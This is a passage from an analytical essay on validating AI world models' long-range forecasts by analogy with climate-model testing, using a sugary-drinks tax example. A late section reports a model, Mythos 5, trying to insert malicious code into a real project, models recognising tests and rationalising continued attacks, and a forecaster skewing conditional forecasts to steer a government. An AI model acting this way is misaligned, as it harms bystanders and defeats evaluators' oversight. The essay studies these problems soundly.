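That comparison would have some of the same problems as backtesting. A present-day model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, selected the events for the 1913 test, so the list is biased towards events that turned out to be famous. A list of forecasting questions made this way would contain too many wars that broke out and too few that never did. A fair test would need questions that people were asking at the time, perhaps taken from newspapers and parliamentary debates.

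The result would also be evidence about the training method more than about any system in use. The CESM2 model that failed on the ice age was the same one that produced projections, but a model trained only on text that survives from before 1913 would have different weights from a current one, far less data, and no access to modern science. If its probabilities for the 1930s were reliable, that would be encouraging for the method, but a failure might be due to the shortage of text.

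### From a measurable score to an uncheckable one

An emergent constraint for AI would need a score that researchers can measure now and a relation, across many models, between that score and an answer nobody can check. The answer is easy to get, since any language model will give a probability for a statement about 2100. Suppose three models have Brier scores of 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08 on short-range questions, and their probabilities for such a statement are 10, 20 and 30 per cent. The models with better scores give higher probabilities, and a straight line through the three points reaches 70 per cent at a perfect score of zero.

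But no forecaster can score zero on events that are partly chance, and nobody knows the best achievable score. If it is 0.06, the line gives 40 per cent. Climate scientists can measure the Earth's value of x and read the answer off the line at that point. We have nothing comparable to measure for an AI world model, so we would not know where to read the line even if the correlation were perfect.

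ForecastBench offers a more modest relation, between two scores that can both be checked because their questions resolve. Dominus reports that agreement between early and later rankings on market questions levels off at about 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 would be perfect. Around 70 per cent of the systems in the top quarter after 50 days stay there. A natural extension would be to test whether scores on one-month questions predict scores on five-year questions, which would require waiting five years or running a very clean backtest.

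Any relation of this kind, and any vote among several models, is weaker if the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. With four options there are three wrong ones, so models that erred independently and at random would agree a third of the time. Even models with no common origin can be expected to agree somewhat more often than that, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

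The study finds that models' errors are correlated, and substantially more so when two models come from the same developer or share a base architecture. These relationships resemble the family trees of climate models. The study also finds that more accurate models have more correlated errors. So as models improve, they share more of their remaining mistakes, and comparing them becomes less useful for finding errors.

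These measurements concern questions with known answers. Forecasts also have a common source, the market price. Dominus examined 531 sets of forecasts and found that 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with that price. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, some competitors already try to allow for shared errors by adding a model whose errors differ from those of the others in their group, even if it is no more accurate.

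Shared errors weaken a guardrail that combines several systems. If three systems each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, all three will miss the same action only 0.1 per cent of the time. But if half of each system's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, they will all miss at least 5 per cent of dangerous actions.

### Checks that need no outcome

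We can detect some forecasting errors before the outcomes are known, because probabilities must obey rules. For example, the chance of two events both happening must equal the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), also led by Daniel Paleka, measures violations of such rules by calculating how much a trader could be guaranteed to win by betting against the forecaster.

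Suppose a model gives a 50 per cent chance that people land on Mars by 2060, and a 50 per cent chance that, if they do, there will be a permanent base by 2100. The probability of both should then be 25 per cent, but the model gives 40 per cent when asked separately. A trader answers the same three questions with about 0.547, 0.586 and 0.320, which are consistent because the first two multiply to give the third. Each forecast's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and the second question is cancelled if nobody lands by 2060. The trader's total score is about 0.026 higher than the model's whether people land and build a base, land without building one, or do not land. This guaranteed gain measures the model's inconsistency and can be calculated without waiting until 2100.

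Consistency checks are the only tests discussed here that apply directly to answers nobody will ever be able to verify. Bengio and colleagues suggest related checks for their Predictor, such as whether its answer stays the same when the question is paraphrased or translated, and whether it treats a claim differently from a fact. A failure is informative whatever the true answer is, as when climate networks simulated cooler land in a world with warmer oceans. Paleka and colleagues noted in 2025 that language models were still not very consistent, so these checks find faults in practice.

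Passing consistency checks is much weaker evidence. A model that gave a probability of 2 per cent to the landing, 50 per cent to the base if people land, and 1 per cent to both would pass, and so would one that gave 50, 50 and 25 per cent. Developers can also train for consistency. The Scientist AI's training works by removing inconsistencies, so a good result on the same kinds of check would be like a climate model's match with the data used to tune it.

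Probabilities can even obey every rule of probability and still be dangerously wrong. If we start with correct probabilities, divide the probability of each harmful outcome by ten, and scale up the harmless ones in proportion so that the total is still one, the result is perfectly consistent. A guardrail that used it would underestimate every risk of harm by a factor of ten.

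## Which of the arguments hold for AI world models, and on what conditions?

Suppose a country is considering a tax on sugary drinks, to start in 2030. An AI world model gives a 70 per cent chance that in 2075 the country will have at least 10 per cent fewer people with type 2 diabetes than it would have had without the tax. Nobody can check this before the vote, or fully check it even in 2075, because researchers will have to estimate how many people would have had diabetes without the tax.

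The table applies the climate arguments to this forecast. Its judgements about AI and the later judgements about the tax are inferences from the climate results, unless they are attributed to a named source.

| Argument | Premise that supports it for climate | Does an AI world model meet the premise? | What it could justify about the 70 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-forecast reliability | The same cloud formulas affect tomorrow's weather and long-term warming | Unknown | Lowering it, if short forecasts about similar taxes are overconfident |
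| Past performance | Scientists published projections decades before the outcomes | Not yet | Some trust in early effects, such as lower sales |
| Distant regimes | The model that makes the projection can also simulate an ice age | Partly, in simulated worlds | Rejecting a system that fails badly |
| Relations across models | Researchers can measure the Earth's own value of the predictor | No | Choosing between systems |
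| Combined evidence | Different kinds of evidence have mostly separate errors | Only with evidence from outside the AI and its training text | Raising it, if independent evidence agrees |

### Short forecasts and shared mechanisms

For a tax on sugary drinks to reduce diabetes, higher prices have to lead people to buy fewer drinks and gain less weight, so that fewer of them develop diabetes decades later. An AI can build up a track record of predicting the change in sales, because sales figures are available within months, but the effect on diabetes takes too long to appear for it to do the same there.

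Modellers wrote the code, so they know that a weather forecast and a climate projection use the same cloud formula. A network trained on text might forecast sales from how shoppers respond to prices, but answer the 2075 question by imitating the tone of public-health reports. Its record on sales would then be no evidence that its answer about 2075 is accurate.

Bengio and colleagues assume that future events share causal mechanisms with past ones. This is plausible for how the body processes sugar, but less so for how shoppers respond to a price, which depends on what else they can buy. Cheap weight-loss drugs could also weaken the link between sugar and weight. Some deeper mechanism may cover both past and future, but past data may not reveal it. The assumption also concerns the causal models that the Predictor is meant to approximate, so it doesn't guarantee that the trained network uses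 the shared mechanism.

Language models often fail to apply a mechanism even when they have the information they need. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on simulated worlds, which can be run forward immediately to score the forecasts. In one test, the models read a report on an epidemic, including the disease's parameters, and forecast new infections over the next 20 or 40 days. Only seven did better than a simple set of epidemic equations started from the same report. Lee and colleagues used the lowest reasoning setting where they could control it, so the models may be able to do better.

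Their long-range forecasts also tended to be too low, a fault that a short record might not reveal. In a strategy game, the outcome 150 turns ahead exceeded the models' 75th percentile 55.8 per cent of the time, when it should have done so at most 25 per cent of the time. The team found the same fault in forecasts of historical measles cases in the United States.

A correction fitted to short forecasts may therefore be too weak for long ones. If Platt scaling fitted to the AI's sales forecasts gave b = 0.7, its 70 per cent forecast for 2075 would become 64 per cent. But we could not tell from the sales record whether the right figure was 64 or 50 per cent.

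### What interpretability would have to supply

When CESM2 simulated the ice age as too cold, its developers could replace one cloud formula at a time until they found the fault. Laboratory physics also supports the model's equations for fluid motion and radiation, which is a reason to expect them to hold in a warmer climate. A learned model has no list of equations to inspect or replace.

Interpretability researchers try to identify the computations inside a network. To support the argument from short forecasts, they would have to do the equivalent of swapping a cloud formula in a climate model. They would have to find the part of the network that represents shoppers' response to prices, and show that altering this part changes both the sales forecast and the 2075 forecast in the right way.

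Investigators often rely on weaker evidence, such as the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, with full access to this reasoning. They call the reasoning crucial to their work but say it is unclear how to verify it, because it comes from the models under investigation.

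They also edited the summary from which a model resumed its task and checked whether its behaviour changed, a method that does not depend on the model's account of itself. Researchers could test the tax forecast in a similar way, by telling the AI that shoppers barely respond to prices and asking about 2075 again. If the answer stayed at 70 per cent, the AI's skill at forecasting sales would be irrelevant to the 2075 forecast.

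The Scientist AI design would make some of the reasoning easier to inspect, because its Explainer would put intermediate claims into words. Training would penalise explanations whose steps do not support their conclusion. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network could still encode beliefs that its explanations never state. They argue that the Predictor would be dangerous only if it made many coordinated errors, which should be rare. But their safety argument does not cover errors caused by too little data or computation, and a wrong figure for a drinks tax could easily be such an error.

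### Building a record on past policies

Sawyer's 1972 projection supports later climate models to some extent because they share its basic physics. No AI world model has a comparable record. By the time one does, its developers will probably have replaced it, and the record will support trust in the successor only if the two models work in similar ways.

Backtests are quicker, but the model's training data may already include the outcomes. *SocietyBench* (2026) tries to prevent this by replacing every name and shifting every date. The model then estimates whether events will happen within a given period, and when. Changing the names and dates should reduce leaks, although a model might still recognise a distinctive sequence of events, and removing the names removes information that a real forecaster would have.

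*No Note Is an Island* (2026) contains a short-range version of the diabetes question, in which language models forecast how five policies would affect activity on Weibo Annotations, a crowdsourced fact-checking system on a Chinese social network. For each policy, the researchers fitted a statistical model to earlier data and used it to estimate what activity would have been without the policy. They counted the effect as an increase or decrease if actual activity differed from this estimate by more than 20 per cent.

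The same procedure could score forecasts about drinks taxes, but it has two weaknesses. The 40 questions came from only five policies, so they are far from independent. The answer treated as correct also depends on a second model, whose estimate covers at most 90 days. An estimate of diabetes after 45 years without a tax would be much less certain.

### Scoring the response apart from the choice

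A climate projection can be right about how the climate responds to emissions even if it is wrong about the emissions themselves, so Hausfather and colleagues compared implied transient climate response (TCR) as well as temperature. An AI's forecasts can be scored in the same way.

Suppose the AI forecasts that sales of sugary drinks will fall by 20 per cent within two years, assuming the tax raises prices by 20 per cent. Parliament then halves the tax. Prices rise by 10 per cent and sales fall by 11 per cent. With the skill score used for old climate projections, where 1 is perfect:

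skill on the total fall = 1 − |20 − 11| / 11 = 0.18

skill on the fall per point of price = 1 − |1.0 − 1.1| / 1.1 = 0.91

The AI was wrong about parliament but nearly right about shoppers, and only the second score bears on how well it understands the tax.

The correction is less reliable here than in climate science. If sales would have fallen by 3 per cent anyway because of a cool summer, the tax caused a fall of only 8 per cent, and the second score drops to 0.75. Climate scientists can express the effects of different gases in watts per square metre, but a tax, an advertising ban and a change in school meals have no common unit. A government may also introduce a tax because attitudes to sugar are already changing, in which case those attitudes partly cause both the price rise and the fall in sales.

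A forecaster could also excuse any failure by blaming an assumption afterwards. To prevent this, the AI should give forecasts for several possible price rises before the vote. Researchers would then score the forecast whose assumed price rise was closest to the actual one. This is possible only if users can vary each influence separately, as Beucler and colleagues require of AI climate models.

The real world reveals only one of the possible outcomes, but a simulator can reveal them all. Lee and colleagues replayed each simulated world 1,000 times, with and without an intervention such as a vaccination campaign. If an event happens in a share q of the replays and the AI gives it a probability f, its excess Brier score is:

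excess score = (f − q)²

If an event happened in 620 replays, a forecast of 70 per cent would have an excess score of 0.0064, whatever happened in any single run.

All 23 models in the comparison forecast the effects of vaccination better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine. In the strategy game, Lee and colleagues told the models a fact about the future and asked them to revise an earlier forecast. Where the fact mattered, 86 to 94 per cent of the revisions went in the right direction, but many were the wrong size, and on average the revised forecasts were no more accurate. An earlier paper with the same main title, *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), included a small placebo test with one model. The test suggested that such changes in score depend on the intervention itself and not just on the word "if".

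These results suggest that the direction of the tax's effect deserves more trust than its size. The 70 per cent depends on the size, because a 9 per cent fall in diabetes would miss the target.

### Distant regimes in simulated worlds

With a simulated world, researchers can test the system that people plan to use, whereas a model trained only on text from before 1913 lets them test only the training method. Researchers can generate new worlds, so the system cannot have memorised the outcomes. They could also change the rules step by step, for example by adding a cheap weight-loss drug, to find where the system's forecasts fail.

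In the strategy game, the models received the state of play at turn 60, before most quantities had started to grow strongly. None of the 24 models forecast later quantities as well as a baseline that added the average change seen in other games. The baseline had an advantage because those games showed how play usually develops. But a government asking about 2075 has no other histories of the twenty-first century to average, so it would depend on the AI to predict such growth.

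Success in a simulator would be harder to interpret. People wrote the simulator's rules, and the AI may have read about them, so a good score might show only that it can apply rules it already knew. Ice-age proxies are measurements of a real climate that nobody designed, and simulated worlds have no equivalent evidence.

### Relations across models and combined evidence

Researchers can check whether models that score better in simulated worlds also do better on real questions. Lee and colleagues found that they tended to, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.86 on two of three other forecasting benchmarks. Much of this relation may reflect general ability. When the team controlled for a broad index of capability, the relation stayed positive, but the uncertainty ranges included zero. For the vaccination forecasts alone, the correlation with ForecastBench scores was 0.45 across 17 models, with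 an uncertainty range from −0.14 to 0.88.

This evidence could help a government choose an AI system, but it cannot improve the 70 per cent estimate, because a simulation score describes the AI, not the world.

Combining evidence works better if some of it comes from outside the AI, because a backtest, a simulation and a consistency check all test the same network. Suppose the tax initially seemed as likely as not to meet its target, and a medical study and the AI each put the probability at 70 per cent, or odds of 2.33 to 1. If their errors are independent, the odds multiply to 5.4 to 1, or 84 per cent. If the AI got its figure from that study, the combined probability is still 70 per cent. That is a serious possibility for any system trained on published research, so users would need to know what was in its training data. A trial that finishes after the training data ends would be safer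 evidence.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

A climate projection describes what would happen on a stated emissions path, so it isn't wrong if people respond to it by cutting emissions. People's response to a forecast about a policy can make it wrong, unless that forecast is conditional too. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts the economist Oskar Morgenstern's argument that any authoritative economic forecast would undermine itself by changing the activity it was meant to predict. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied the problem in machine learning, where researchers call it performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a shift in the data caused by the model itself. In the notation used earlier for the transfer problem, issuing the forecast changes Q.

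Suppose the tax has an 80 per cent chance of reaching its target if parliament keeps it and a 10 per cent chance if parliament repeals it early. Parliament will keep it only if the published forecast is at least 50 per cent. A forecast of 80 per cent would be correct because it would lead parliament to keep the tax, and a forecast of 10 per cent would also be correct because it would lead to repeal. A forecaster therefore can't choose between the two on accuracy alone.

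Sometimes no forecast can be correct. Suppose instead that parliament will add other health measures only if the forecast is below 50 per cent, and that the chance of success is 80 per cent with them and 30 per cent without. Any forecast below 50 per cent then makes the chance 80 per cent, and any other forecast makes it 30 per cent. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered Morgenstern's objection by showing that a self-consistent forecast exists if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, but here the chance drops abruptly when the forecast reaches 50 per cent.

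*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible under a different standard, where a prediction counts as accurate if statistical tests cannot distinguish predicted outcomes from real ones. It also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. The forecast that leads to the tax's repeal illustrates how a prediction can be both accurate and harmful.

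The remedy suggested by climate science is to forecast each choice separately, giving 80 per cent if parliament keeps the tax and 10 per cent if it doesn't. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses the IPCC's temperature projections as an example. The remedy works if the forecast can affect the outcome only through the stated choice. If drinks companies also read the forecast and change their recipes, the forecast must specify the recipes too.

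Conditional forecasts create a new problem for scoring. Suppose a government will adopt whichever of two policies has the higher forecast chance of success. Policy A would succeed half the time and policy B a quarter of the time. An honest forecaster gives A a 50 per cent chance and B 25 per cent, the government adopts A, and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives A 20 per cent and leaves B at 25, the government adopts B, and the expected score improves to 0.19. Because A is never tried, nobody can check the false forecast against an outcome.

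Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this in general. One of their solutions subtracts an estimate of how unpredictable the outcome was. In the example, this makes the expected score zero for either policy, so steering the government towards B brings no advantage. But this solution requires repeated cases, and there may be only one case of a national tax.

The Scientist AI design is meant to remove the incentive during training. Its developers would train the Predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward it for the effects of its published answers. The Predictor could still estimate what would happen if people saw a particular forecast. If several forecasts were self-consistent, separate software would choose between them by rules that people can audit. Someone would still have to decide whether to publish 80 or 10 per cent, which is a political choice as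 well as a scientific one.

### Can a predictor recognise a test?

When we rely on tests, we assume that a system makes the same errors on a question whether it is being tested or used. This holds for a climate model because nothing in its equations depends on why someone is running it, although the modellers know which observations will serve as tests and may tune the model to them.

Some AI agents seem to recognise tests. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a software project run by real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi and colleagues then placed eight models in 100 similar simulated situations. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 0.3 per cent for the later Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5.

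The researchers could not tell whether this large apparent improvement meant that the newer Anthropic models were better aligned or better at recognising the test, because those models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

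More realistic tests can reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports test transcripts that the tested models could not reliably distinguish from real use. Such realism is harder to achieve for long-range forecasts, because a model can infer from the question whether it could be a test. A question about last month's sales could be one, but nobody can mark an answer about 2075 for decades.

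Järviniemi and colleagues studied only agents working on cybersecurity tasks, so applying their findings to a predictor without goals is an inference. A system will behave differently in a test only if it can recognise the test and has some reason or learned tendency to respond differently. An accurate predictor could probably recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues want their predictor to keep no memory between questions, but a single question can be enough to identify a test.

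Their design is meant to remove that reason. The Predictor would never be rewarded for passing a test or for the consequences of its answers, and Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that it would have no freedom to choose its output, which must be the best available estimate of a probability. The incident gives this idea some indirect support. When asked directly, Mythos 5 often said that an attack would harm real people, even when it went on attacking. But when asked whether its target was real, it also gave many invalid reasons for thinking the person was simulated, all of which favoured continuing the task. It gave such reasons more often the further it had progressed in the task. A predictor with no task to finish would lack that source of bias.

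A predictor could still treat tests differently without any motive. Training on questions with known answers might improve one set of internal computations, while questions about the distant future rely on another. The test scores would then be misleading. Researchers could look for this by presenting the tax question once as an exercise and once as advice for tomorrow's vote, with parliament's decision specified in both, and checking that the two probabilities match.

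Most current AI forecasters are general language models, and some have tools that let them act. The Institute's findings therefore apply more directly to these models than to the proposed Predictor. Bengio and colleagues note that a system built around their Predictor could be an agent even if the Predictor is not.

### The optimistic and sceptical readings

An optimist can point out that social policy, unlike climate science, offers repeated cases, since many cities and countries can tax drinks at different rates and times, while there is only one Earth. An AI could learn the effect of price from places where prices rose without a change in attitudes or incomes. Networks can't separate carbon dioxide from ocean warming in this way using the historical climate record. Researchers can also use simulations to create as many new tests as they want, and scores on them rise with general capability,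 with a correlation of 0.86 in Lee and colleagues' study. A Predictor that worked as intended would also become less certain when the data did not settle how a new drug would change the tax's effect. On this view, a carefully tested system could eventually give better long-range advice than human experts, who face the same lack of feedback.

A sceptic can reply that no law limits how many people will have diabetes in 2075 in the way that physics limits the climate's response to forcing. A new drug could make the tax irrelevant, and we could not foresee that by studying any number of past taxes. Bengio and colleagues expect unjustified confidence to become rare across the questions a Predictor normally receives, but acknowledge that it could remain on particular ones. They compare this with established theories that fail when experiments reach new conditions, and a question about 2075 may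 involve new conditions too. Several premises of their accuracy argument still need testing, including that the Predictor will learn what its statements are supposed to mean.

The sceptic has the better case today on the figure of 70 per cent, but the optimist does on the first links in the chain, where an AI could earn trust by forecasting how sales respond to each price rise in many places. How much this matters depends on the decision. If the tax is worth adopting at any probability above 30 per cent, the government doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 50 or 70. If the tax is worth adopting only if the probability is at least 65 per cent, none of the available tests would justify relying on the AI's answer.
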